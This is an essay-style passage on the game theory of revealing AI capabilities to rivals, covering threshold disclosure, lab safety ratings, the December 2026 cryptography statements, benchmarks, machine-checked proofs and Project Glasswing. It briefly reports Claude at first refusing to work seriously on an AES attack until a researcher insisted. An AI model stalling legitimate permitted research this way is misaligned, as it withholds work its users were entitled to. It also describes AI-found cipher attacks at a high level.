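A state deciding how much to reveal about an AI capability has three options. It can prove an exact figure, such as the share of test networks its system breaks into. It can prove only that the capability is above or below a named level, which is called *threshold disclosure*. Or it can stay silent, though the rival will draw conclusions from that too.

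### Why silence looks like weakness

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that anyone who can prove good news without any loss will find it hard to stay silent. Suppose a state's strength is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Only the state knows the number, and it wants its rival's estimate to be as high as possible. It can prove the exact figure without any loss.

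If states of every strength kept silent, the rival would estimate each one's strength at 0.5. Any state stronger than that would gain by proving its strength. The rival would then know that silent states lie between 0 and 0.5 and would lower its estimate of them to 0.25, so states above 0.25 would prove their strength too. This process, called *unraveling*, continues until only the weakest state has nothing to gain by proving its strength.

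Unraveling depends on conditions that often don't hold for AI. The rival has to know that the state has measured its own strength and could prove it, but a laboratory may not have tested its model yet. Every state must also want to look strong, which isn't true of one that fears a preventive attack. Finally, proving strength must cause the state no loss, but proving an AI capability can cause copying loss and countermeasure loss.

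### When proof has a price

Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model added a cost to publishing. A manager decides whether to publish private information about a company, but doing so may help competitors. Investors therefore can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or good news that would cost too much to share.

Suppose that exact proof now costs the state 0.2 in leaks, and that its payoff is the rival's estimate minus this cost. Let *x* be the strength at which a state is indifferent between proof and silence. Proof gives it *x* − 0.2. Silent states lie between 0 and *x*, so the rival estimates their strength at *x*/2. Setting the two equal gives

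x − 0.2 = x/2, so x = 0.4

States above 0.4 disclose because they gain more from proof than from silence. They make up 60 percent of cases, so the average loss from leaks across all cases is 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.12.

With any other cost *c*, the cutoff is 2*c*. At a cost of 0.4, only the top fifth disclose, and the average leak cost falls to 0.08. At 0.5 or above, nobody discloses.

Disclosure loses the states 0.12 on average and gains them nothing as a group. A rival that reasons correctly is right on average, so its average estimate is 0.5 whether or not the states disclose. A state that could commit to silence before learning its strength would expect 0.5, compared with 0.38 when it is free to choose. But a state that then learned its strength was 0.9 would want to break that commitment.

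### Adding a threshold

Suppose the state can also obtain a certificate that its strength is at least 0.5. Using the certificate lowers the state's payoff by only 0.05, because a pass gives a rival fewer clues about the method than an exact score does.

Let *y* be the strength at which a state is indifferent between the certificate and exact proof. States from 0.5 to *y* use the certificate, so the rival estimates their strength at the middle of that range:

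y − 0.2 = (0.5 + y)/2 − 0.05, so y = 0.8

States from 0.5 to 0.8 therefore use the certificate, which gives each of them 0.65 − 0.05 = 0.60. States above 0.8 still use exact proof because, with only the certificate, the rival would take them for average members of the group. States from 0.4 to 0.5 can't get the certificate and still prefer exact proof to silence.

Exact disclosure falls from 60 percent of cases to 30 percent. The average leak cost is now (0.3 × 0.2) + (0.3 × 0.05), or 0.075. The same method gives the results for other thresholds:

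| Certificate on offer | Silent | Certificate | Exact proof | Average leak cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0% | 60% | 0.12 |
| At least 0.3 | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.095 |
| At least 0.5 | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.075 |
| At least 0.8 | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0.09 |

The certificate makes no state worse off in this example, but it gives states just below the threshold a strong incentive to cheat. A state at 0.5 ends up with 0.60, while one at 0.49 has to give exact proof, which reduces its payoff, and ends up with 0.29. The rival should therefore worry most about states that only just pass.

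### Why a coarse grade can tell a rival more

Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) show in *Coarse Grades* that the rival can gain when states replace exact figures with a pass, because more states are willing to take part.

In this model, a certifier wants the public to estimate firms' quality as accurately as possible. Applying for certification is voluntary and costs the same whatever grade a firm gets. Suppose quality is uniform from 0 to 1 and applying costs 0.4. If the certifier publishes exact scores, only firms above 0.8 apply. If it instead gives a plain pass to firms between 0.4 and 0.8 and exact scores only to those above, 60 percent apply, and the public's average squared error falls from about 0.043 to 0.011.

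Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that publishing every exact score is never the most informative scheme. The best one is either pass-fail or "honors" grading, which gives exact scores only to the top group. The 0.3 threshold in the table above works similarly. It leads to disclosure in states from 0.3 to 0.4, where there would otherwise be silence, and the rival's average squared error falls slightly, from 0.0053 to 0.0045.

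Real labels seem to fit the theory. Harbaugh and Rasmusen looked at 174 voluntary environmental labels and found only five with exact grades or more than a few levels. All five mandatory labels were detailed. Five mandatory labels is a small sample, but the difference makes sense, since a government that can compel firms to take part doesn't need to attract them with a vague grade.

The certifier has to commit to withholding exact scores. A firm that scored 0.79 would want everyone to know. If firms could freely publish their scores, the best in the pass group would do so, the average score of the rest would fall, and unraveling would start again. An institute that tests AI models and publishes only passes would need rules about what developers may publish themselves.

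### Choosing the test before seeing the result

Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) is about how to design a test to influence another person's decision. The designer chooses the test before learning the result and can't hide or alter the result.

Suppose strength is again uniform from 0 to 1, leaks do the state no harm, and the rival backs down only if its estimate is at least 0.7. If the state stays silent, the rival estimates 0.5 and never backs down. If the state always reveals its exact strength, the rival backs down 30 percent of the time. But if the state commits to a pass-fail test with a pass mark of 0.4, states that pass have an average strength of 0.7, so the rival backs down 60 percent of the time.

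No test can do better, because any group that includes more than 60 percent of cases has an average below 0.7. The rival knows the pass mark and draws the right conclusion from a pass. Kamenica's review of this research includes the example of a planner who might make everyone better off by publishing only partial information about banks' solvency.

All this depends on the state setting the threshold before it knows its result. If it could choose afterwards, it would pick the highest threshold it could pass, so the rival would learn to read "at least 0.4" as "about 0.4" and would stand firm. A laboratory that announces a new benchmark and its own high score on the same day has the same problem.

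### Deliberate ambiguity about arms

A state may want neither to prove nor to deny that it has a capability. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) describes how Saddam Hussein told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction but refused to remove all doubt in public, because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack.

In the model, a small power can try to acquire advanced weapons and can let in inspectors who never make mistakes. A big power then decides whether to attack. It may be a dove that never attacks, a hawk that always does, or an opportunist that attacks only if it thinks the small power is weak enough.

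Baliga and Sjöström find that a small power can stay silent about its weapons even when inspectors could verify them. If the big power cared only about whether states were armed, silence should unravel, because armed states would invite inspectors and everyone else would look weak. But the big power also worries about the small power's intentions, since there is a small chance that its leader is "crazy" and would share the weapons with terrorists. Inspectors can count weapons but can't verify the leader's intentions, and the big power might treat an unexpected display of weapons as a sign of a dangerous leader.

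Ambiguity can also reduce the incentive to arm. Suppose the small power loses 100 in an attack if it is unarmed and 80 if it is armed. The chance of an attack is 40 percent if the big power knows it is unarmed and 10 percent if it knows it is armed. With inspections, having weapons cuts the expected loss from 40 to 8, so they are worth 32. Without inspections, weapons can't change the chance of an attack, because the big power doesn't know about them. They only reduce the loss by 20 if an attack happens, so they are worth at most 0.4 × 20, or 8.

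A weapons programme that cost 20 would be worthwhile only if the small power could show the result. If it cost 5, the small power would sometimes arm even if it kept its weapons hidden, which would deter some opportunists.

The difficulty here is that neither side can commit itself. The big power would like to promise not to attack a state that inspectors find unarmed, but an opportunistic one would break that promise. By not demanding inspections, the big power avoids learning what would tempt it to attack. But ambiguity isn't always good for the small power, because opportunists sometimes attack it when it is armed.

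A government worried about a rival's AI might face a similar choice. If it insists on knowing exactly how capable the rival's systems are, a weaker rival may rush to build systems it can show. But the model assumes that the small power arms mainly for protection. AI systems also earn money and speed up research, so a rival would have reasons to build them even if nobody asked to see them.

### Laboratories' thresholds as signals

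Large AI developers publish safety frameworks that name levels of dangerous capability and the precautions the developer will take at each level. OpenAI's 2025 framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the Critical level and that it would at first limit the model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers. A rival can learn from the rating that the model has at least a certain level of skill, but not which flaws the model found or how OpenAI trained it.

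OpenAI published the definition before it tested Astra, so it couldn't simply choose a flattering threshold afterwards. But OpenAI wrote the definition, can revise it, and judged its own model against it. Outside testing helps with the problem of self-assessment, and Britain's AI Security Institute reported results that support the rating, as a later section describes.

A rival also can't tell from a Critical rating alone whether OpenAI was under more pressure to exaggerate the capability or to play it down. The rating may impress investors, but it also brings restrictions that delay sales. Axios describes OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to convince investors that their businesses are growing while assuring governments that their models are safe.

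Critical is the highest level on OpenAI's scale, so the scale can't distinguish a model that barely qualifies from one far beyond it. Honors grading does the opposite and gives exact scores to the best. Withholding exact scores for the strongest models makes sense if those scores would help rivals most, but the scale becomes less informative as more models reach Critical.

A developer should also be careful about advertising that it has passed an easy threshold. *False Modesty* (Harbaugh and To, 2017) finds that when the audience has some information of its own, the weakest of those with good news have the most to gain by boasting, so a boast can make the speaker look bad. A developer that everyone expects to be far ahead may do better to say nothing about a modest result.

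As more laboratories publish ratings, one that doesn't will look as though it is hiding something or has no good results to report. Rivals can't infer this as reliably about models that a company keeps for its own use. They know that laboratories hold unreleased models but not whether anyone has rated them, so a missing rating doesn't prove to them that a model is weak.

### The December 2026 statements on cryptography

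Encryption protects data by making anyone without the key solve a very hard mathematical problem. RSA, an old and common method, relies on how hard it is to split a large number into its prime factors. Elliptic-curve cryptography uses a different problem and shorter keys. A large quantum computer could break both, so the US standards agency NIST has approved post-quantum replacements, most of them based on mathematical structures called lattices.

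On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography. Outside experts judged that the attack posed no practical threat. Two days later, the NSA and two other US bodies announced that American AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use." Matishak and Martin (2026) noted in *Feds* that it wasn't clear at first whether the agencies meant Anthropic's published research.

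On December 3 Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned other algorithms. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he wouldn't name them. NIST posted a short statement the same day. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) criticises it for leaving out the most important facts. On December 5 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly confirmed that they had made the discoveries.

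| Who and when | What they said | What they withheld | What they ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies, December 2 | AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in use | The companies, the algorithms and the type of attack | An "immediate and widespread threat" |
| NCSC, December 3 | The discovery was new and valid | The algorithms, and whether an attack needs a quantum computer | That the discovery was Anthropic's published research |
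| NIST, December 3 | Organisations should switch to post-quantum standards faster | Which current standards are in doubt | That the research Anthropic reported undermines the post-quantum standards |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, December 5 | Each had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics, using unreleased models | The algorithms, their methods and the exact dates | An immediate threat to the public, any effect on NIST's post-quantum standards, and a link to Anthropic's published research |

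The companies protected their methods but still caused an existence leak, because a foreign laboratory now knows that AI can find new weaknesses in cryptography that experts have studied for decades. It also knows that two companies did so separately, which makes the result look less like luck. The companies withheld the dates, which made it harder to work out which of their models did it first.

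### How ruling things out narrows the search

The agencies couldn't tell people to replace weak encryption without saying what was safe to use instead. Each time they said something was safe, they narrowed down where the weakness could be.

The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda needed only a few hours to produce a specific guess. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026), the reasoning runs as follows:

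1. The NSA told everyone to move to the post-quantum standards, so those were probably sound.
2. The discovery came from AI companies, and nobody mentioned progress in building quantum computers, so the attack probably runs on ordinary ones.
3. The NSA told operators to look for most elliptic curves, including P-256 and the family that includes Curve25519, both of which are very common on the internet. It also listed a method that mostly uses curves of about the same size.
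4. It accepted RSA and a larger curve, P-384, as temporary substitutes.

Valsorda concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought.

Other readers found the NSA's list less revealing. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, points out that the agency usually recommends only one algorithm of each type, so an omitted algorithm isn't necessarily insecure. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi noted that the NSA had dropped P-256 from its approved list a decade earlier (summarised in int08h, 2026, *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked*).

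To see why this objection matters, suppose a rival initially thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the weakness is in P-256. The NSA would certainly flag P-256 if it were weak, but under its existing policy there is a 90 percent chance it would flag P-256 even if it were not. Seeing P-256 on the list should then raise the rival's estimate only to about 27 percent.

Changes in behaviour may be better evidence. According to int08h, Google's Chrome team announced on December 3 that from March 15, 2027 the browser would stop trusting P-256 keys belonging to the organisations that vouch for websites. Suppose Google had a 50 percent chance of doing this if P-256 were weak and a 5 percent chance otherwise. The rival's estimate would jump from 27 percent to about 79 percent. It should rise less if Google was only reacting to the same public speculation. (A later section discusses early migration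 as a signal.)

Rumours narrowed the search further. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had said P-256 was broken, in the cryptographer's technical sense. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects this and other reactions, including the mathematician John D. Cook's account of speculation that a new method reduces the security of an *N*-bit curve from *N*/2 bits to *N*/3. The security of a 256-bit curve would then fall from 128 bits to about 85. An attack would still take an enormous amount of computing, but trillions of times less than before. Neither the companies nor the agencies have confirmed any of this.

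Some of the guesses were about the NSA's own secrets. *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) treats the decision to drop P-256 as a reason to suspect that the agency already knew of a weakness and kept quiet about it. This is speculation, but it shows how a partial disclosure can lead people to search the speaker's past behaviour for clues.

The process resembles unraveling, because once officials had cleared some algorithms, their silence about the rest looked like an admission. If a weakness could be in any one of four places, clearing three identifies the fourth. An agency can avoid this only by refusing to comment on any algorithm, including the ones it knows are safe, and by doing so consistently from before it has anything to hide.

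### How vagueness confused officials and markets

The NSA's statements were precise enough to help a skilled cryptographer but too vague for almost everyone else. Garrett writes that readers took the advice to mean that all cryptography was broken, that everything was fine, or that it depended.

Even people with inside information gave conflicting impressions. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said the company had been briefed and told people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) recounts that he then backed off and advised them to follow the NSA's guidelines. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the warnings. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) quotes experts who saw no evidence that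 AI had cracked modern encryption.

British officials answered different questions within days of each other, which made their advice appear to change. On December 2, the NCSC's advice on Anthropic's published research was for organisations to keep to their existing schedules, according to *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026). After the American warning, the NCSC called for urgent action. *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026) reports that the prime minister's office meanwhile described the danger as serious but neither imminent nor pervasive.

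Investors had to guess as well. Bitcoin, which depends on a 256-bit elliptic curve, fell to a two-year low (Constantin, *Prince*, 2026), and cybersecurity shares rose sharply. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes a US official who added, "People don't need to hoard food."

CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (2026) attributes increasingly dire speculation to an "information vacuum". The joint statement of December 5 was partly meant to calm people. Soghoian worries about more lasting harm, because organisations that panic may replace their encryption without enough planning or testing, and a rushed upgrade can take important systems offline.

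The officials' main reassurance relied on a threshold, "immediate and widespread", that nobody defined. It could mean that no attack was possible yet. Valsorda thought it could also mean that an attack was barely practical and affordable only to a few organisations. A bank and an intelligence target would need to respond very differently to those two possibilities.

A numerical threshold might have prevented some of the confusion. If it was true, the agencies could have said, without naming an algorithm, that breaking a single key by any method they knew of would still cost more than $10 million. Ordinary users would have learned that nobody was about to empty their bank accounts, and governments would have learned that their most valuable secrets might be at risk.

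But the agencies would have had to keep the figure up to date. Once they had published it, people would have expected them to repeat it, and the first time they declined, rivals would have concluded that the cost had fallen below $10 million.

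## Public benchmarks and solved problems as proof

A developer can prove some AI capabilities publicly without giving anyone access to the system. The two simplest ways are to publish a score on a well-known test and to solve a problem that no one else has been able to solve.

### What a benchmark score tells a rival

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed scoring method. An honest score, like any genuine demonstration, gives the rival a minimum estimate of the AI's capabilities.

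A benchmark score may overstate a model's ability even if the developer reports it honestly. The training data may have included some of the test's questions and answers, which researchers call *contamination*. Suppose a model can solve 60 percent of a test's questions without having seen the answers, but has memorised the answers to 30 percent of them, which are on average as hard as the rest. It will score 0.3 + (0.7 × 0.6), or 72 percent, and a rival can't tell from the score whether the model memorised answers or is better at solving the questions.

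A benchmark also stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right, a problem called *saturation*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and 100 percent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Like OpenAI's Critical rating, these scores can't show a rival how far the model's abilities extend beyond the top of the scale.

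### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the American nonprofit ARC Prize, is a set of simple computer games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting, and humans can solve all of the games.

In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 percent, but *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) notes that it did so only with a special setup. On the standard setup it scored 70.3 percent.

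The difference came from the *harness*, the software around a model that controls what it can remember and which tools it can use. With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness uses features OpenAI built for its own models to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to compress long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a similar gap for the previous model, which scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with the adapted one. The adapted run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

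ARC Prize publishes the standard score to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the adapted score to show what a model can do with the support its developer designed for it. A rival worried about what the model might do to it should care more about the adapted score, because anyone using the model in earnest would give it that support.

For the same reason, a low score is poor evidence that a model is weak. Even with the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored from 17.5 to 62.7 percent, depending on the reasoning effort testers selected. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how an older model's score improved without further training.

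Comparing the two harnesses shows that a saturated score can hide improvement. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the score rose by 0.1 points on the adapted harness and by 7.6 on the standard one. But a rival that sees both scores also learns that preserving a model's reasoning adds 30 points or more on this test, and it can try this with its own models.

It's less clear what a good score proves about other tasks. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won this year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 percent, using software that anyone can download and run offline. The competition's conditions were different, so the result doesn't show that the software is as good as Astra, but it does show that a high score on these games doesn't require a leading laboratory's model. ARC Prize says that the games have fixed rules and goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world. A high score gives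 a government only indirect evidence of whether a model can break into its networks.

### Keeping the questions secret

ARC Prize ran these tests on questions it doesn't publish, which makes it much harder for a developer to train a model on them. But the rival can't repeat the test, so it has to trust ARC Prize to keep the questions from the developer and report the scores accurately.

The rival also has to trust the developer. A closed model runs on its developer's computers, which receive every test question. The developer could save the questions and train its next model on them, or secretly let a different system answer some of them. Using new questions for each test would prevent the developer from training on them in advance, but it would make scores harder to compare over time and wouldn't stop another system from answering. A foreign government may also doubt that an American nonprofit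 would expose cheating by an American company.

### Solving a famous problem

An unsolved problem has no known answer for the model to memorise. If the answer is hard to find but easy to check, the developer can publish it while keeping the model private, and the rival can check it without trusting an examiner.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had settled a question the mathematician Paul Erdős asked in 1946. If you place a given number of points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Nine points spaced one unit apart in a line give 8 pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. Erdős believed that for large numbers of points, no arrangement could do much better than a carefully scaled grid. The model proved him wrong by constructing better arrangements.

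Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof and published a shorter version with their comments (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*). One of them, Daniel Litt, said it didn't take long to become convinced. Noga Alon thought it fair to say that every mathematician in the field had worked on the problem, so a rival had good reason to be impressed by the proof.

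The developer has to be sure the problem is unsolved. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. According to Live in the Future (2026), Thomas Bloom, who runs a database of these problems, showed within days that the model had only found published solutions.

A correct answer also doesn't prove that an AI found it. A company could secretly hire mathematicians and credit their work to its model. This becomes less plausible as the problems get more famous and the number of answers grows. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once, and no company could have bought those from human experts.

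### Letting a computer check the proof

Nine experts won't always be available to check a proof, and a rival may not trust them. A program called a *proof assistant*, such as Lean, can check it instead. The developer writes the proof in a formal language, and Lean confirms that every step follows from the ones before. Anyone can run the check, including a rival government.

In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) used this method for the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the company's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found a proof on the third day and that Lean accepted it. Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of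 course)* (Aaronson, 2026) that he believed the proof before he understood it, because Lean had certified it and human experts had already gone through the argument.

Lean can check proofs that nobody would read. The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which used Anthropic models, came with 17.4 million lines of Lean code (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*).

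However, the certificate covers only the theorem as stated in Lean. In October OpenAI and Anthropic both disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain problems are for computers. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's formal proof covered a weaker theorem than the one OpenAI had announced. A rival therefore needs an expert to compare the formal statement with the claim, but this is much less work than checking the proof.

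A rival can produce its own certificate. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes how outsiders translated the unit distance proof into 14,831 lines of Lean. The translation relies on two older published results, which they checked by hand.

### What the answer gives away

Publishing a proof doesn't give a rival the model that produced it, but news of the proof causes an existence leak, which works like a hint. Timothy Gowers, another of the nine mathematicians, suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. In this case the first hint would be "look for a counterexample." That hint only settles whether to try to prove or disprove the conjecture, but Gowers had never thought of trying to disprove it.

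If experts give a conjecture a 5 percent chance of being false and divide their time accordingly, they can spend twenty times as long looking for a disproof once they hear that someone has found one. Melanie Matchett Wood, also one of the nine, thinks the same group of experts could have found the counterexample in about the time they spent studying the AI's solution, but without the AI's claim they would have had no particular reason to try.

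A developer that wants its result to count as proof should publish the answer with the announcement. Otherwise a rival could use the announcement as a hint to solve the problem too, and the result would no longer set the developer apart.

This is also why a second solution proves less than the first. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the famous P versus NP problem, and OpenAI published its own later that day. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) thought the techniques looked similar, though Anthropic proved a somewhat stronger result. WATTBA's *Ook OpenAI publiceert mogelijk bewijs voor VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that OpenAI dated its proof to November 6. A rival has to trust the company about such a date, unless the company recorded it before publication with one of the cryptographic methods described in a later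 section.

Material published alongside a proof can reveal more about the model than the proof does. OpenAI said that the unit distance proof came from a general-purpose model with no special training in mathematics, so other laboratories can infer that they don't need a specialised system. OpenAI also published an abridged record of the model's reasoning. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* notes that no outside expert saw the original output. An abridged record is less useful to a rival that wants to train on it, but it's also weaker evidence of how the model worked.

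### Attempts, cost and human help

A published solution doesn't show how often the model failed. OpenAI found the unit distance proof while testing its model on a collection of Erdős problems, and Litt observes that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from going through whole lists of problems in this way.

Suppose one model has a 1 percent chance of solving each problem on a list, and another has a 50 percent chance. If the first tries 300 problems, it has a 95 percent chance of solving at least one. A rival that sees a single solution can't tell which model produced it. If each attempt costs $1,000, the first developer spends about $100,000 per solution and the second about $2,000. OpenAI measured how often its models solved the unit distance problem using different amounts of computing power, but this doesn't reveal how they did on the rest of the list.

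The first model could still be dangerous. If a computer can easily check its answers, the model's owner can use only the correct ones.

The human contribution can be just as unclear. The nine mathematicians say that the model produced the unit distance proof in one go, and that people then used another AI tool to improve the explanation. Aaronson didn't know how much of PSI's achievement came from the startup's harness and how much from Anthropic's model. A three-day run is also hard to interpret without knowing how many copies of the model were working at once.

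Rivals may also draw conclusions from what a developer doesn't publish. Aaronson was surprised that the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture wasn't among OpenAI's 372 results. He assumed the company had tried it, and wondered whether it was much harder than the problems the company had solved.

### Attacking a harmless target

Proving a famous theorem is only indirect evidence that an AI has a dangerous ability. A developer can provide more direct evidence by having the AI attack something that resembles a real target but that nobody relies on.

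Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two such attacks, both by Claude Mythos Preview. The first was on HAWK, a method for signing digital messages that was a candidate to become a US standard but was not yet in use. The second was on a weakened version of AES, the encryption method that protects much of the world's data. The weakened version scrambles each message in 7 rounds, while full AES uses 10 with its shortest key. Cryptographers often study versions with fewer rounds.

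| | HAWK | Seven-round AES |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find the attack | About 60 hours | About a week |
| Cost of running the model | About $100,000 | About $100,000 |
| Human help | Occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in this type of cryptography | A custom harness and a few short messages |
| Result | Breaking the smallest version takes about 2³⁸ steps instead of 2⁶⁴ | 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack |
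| How to check it | Run the published code | Work through the mathematics |

The last row matters most to a sceptical rival. Anyone can test the HAWK attack by running it from start to finish against a small version of HAWK. The AES attack can't be tested this way because it requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker. Two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the AES attack was correct, about four times as long as Claude took to find it.

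Anthropic also describes an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. The attack takes less than an hour on a desktop computer, and the researchers test it by choosing a random key and checking whether the attack recovers it. A rival could run the same test by choosing a key and giving the developer the encrypted messages, so the developer would not have to publish its method.

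Countermeasure loss was small because the attacks on HAWK and the shortened ciphers were no use as weapons, but Anthropic gave away more about how to copy the capability. Claude at first refused to work seriously on AES on the grounds that improving on earlier attacks was impossible, and the researcher had to insist that it look for new ideas. Anthropic published the researcher's messages and part of Claude's reasoning, so other laboratories learned that they might get more from their own models by persisting. Anthropic could have proved that the HAWK attack worked without publishing any of this.

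A rival might still have doubted that Claude could find flaws in cryptography that people actually use. The December joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI suggests that the July results were a fair warning.

### Letting the rival set the problems

In all these demonstrations, the developer chose which successes to publish, so it may have shown only what its model does best. In 16th-century Italy, by contrast, mathematicians set problems for each other in public contests for money, reputation and teaching posts. They kept their best methods secret to use in the next contest.

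In 1535 Antonio Maria Fior challenged Niccolò Tartaglia, and each set the other 30 problems. All of Fior's problems depended on a secret rule he had learned for solving one kind of cubic equation. Tartaglia heard that Fior had such a rule, worked one out himself shortly before the deadline, and then solved all 30 problems in about two hours. Tartaglia's own problems were more varied, and Fior did badly on them. A published list of equations Fior had solved would not have revealed how little else he could do.

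The contestants could check each other's answers without knowing the method. For example, 2 is a solution of *x*³ + 6*x* = 20 because 8 + 12 = 20. But the secret rule gives that answer in a longer form:

∛(√108 + 10) − ∛(√108 − 10)

A good mathematician might notice that 10 is half of 20 and that 108 is 10² + 2³, where 2 is a third of 6, and so work out most of the rule. To avoid revealing its method in the same way, a developer should give its answer in the simplest form that the rival can check.

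A rival could set problems for an AI system in the same way, for instance by designing new ciphers and asking the developer to break them. The developer couldn't present only its successes, but it would also show the rival what its system can't do. And the rival might include a problem it wanted solved for its own purposes.

Tartaglia's rule stayed secret after the contest. In 1539 he told it to the mathematician Gerolamo Cardano, who had promised not to publish it. Cardano published it six years later, after learning that someone else had discovered it before Tartaglia.

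## Showing a capability to chosen witnesses

A developer can also show its system privately to a few people, who then tell the rival what they saw. The developer has to trust these witnesses with its secrets, as Tartaglia trusted Cardano, and the rival has to trust their report.

It's hard to find a witness whom both sides trust. A company that works closely with the developer will probably keep the developer's secrets, but the rival has little reason to believe it. The rival would believe its own inspectors, but they would take home everything they learned. A developer can start with the safest witnesses and admit others later if the rival still isn't convinced.

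| Witness | What the witness sees | What could leak | Why the rival might believe the witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected companies | The model's answers about their own software | Outputs, and access through careless or dishonest staff | They repair real products, and outsiders can examine many of the repairs |
| A private testing firm | How the model does on the firm's own tests | Records of the tests | The firm would lose business if its results proved wrong |
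| An allied government's institute | How the model does in simulated attacks | Complete records of simulated attacks | It tests competing developers and reports their failures |
| The rival's own inspectors | Whatever the two sides agree to measure | Anything the inspectors can record or work out | They work for the rival |

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic let selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview instead of putting it on general sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the programme of the same name. Eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, could use the model to look for flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use.

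Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* why Anthropic limited access to the model. It was good at finding flaws, but they were most concerned that it could turn flaws into working attacks and combine them.

The public saw only selected results. Anthropic described some flaws that programmers had already fixed, including a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system. For many other flaws, it published only hash commitments, which the next section explains.

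Anthropic also compared Mythos with its previous flagship model. Mythos produced 181 working attacks on the Firefox browser, while the earlier model produced two, according to *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay by Bruce Schneier and David Lie on Schneier on Security. A rival can learn more from this comparison than from a list of impressive discoveries, because it shows how much better Mythos was at one task.

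Schneier and Lie thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, but complained that it had shown the public only a "highlight reel." Outsiders couldn't tell how often the model reported flaws that didn't exist. Anthropic said its security contractors had agreed with the model's severity ratings 89 percent of the time, but that figure didn't show how many false alarms were in the model's unfiltered output.

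Suppose two models each find 1,000 real flaws, but one also raises 100 false alarms and the other raises 99,000. If an expert needs an hour to check each report, one person would need about half a year to check the first model's reports and about 50 years to check the second's. If a developer published only the real flaws, the two models would look the same. The Firefox figure avoids much of this problem because a computer can quickly test whether an attack works.

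Schneier and Lie also point out that AI models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as popular browsers and operating systems. Many Glasswing partners make this kind of software, so their experience is weak evidence of what Mythos could do to a power station or a medical device. The security company Aisle replicated many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone could use. This casts some doubt on how far ahead Mythos was, though the task is much easier if someone tells the model which part of a program to examine.

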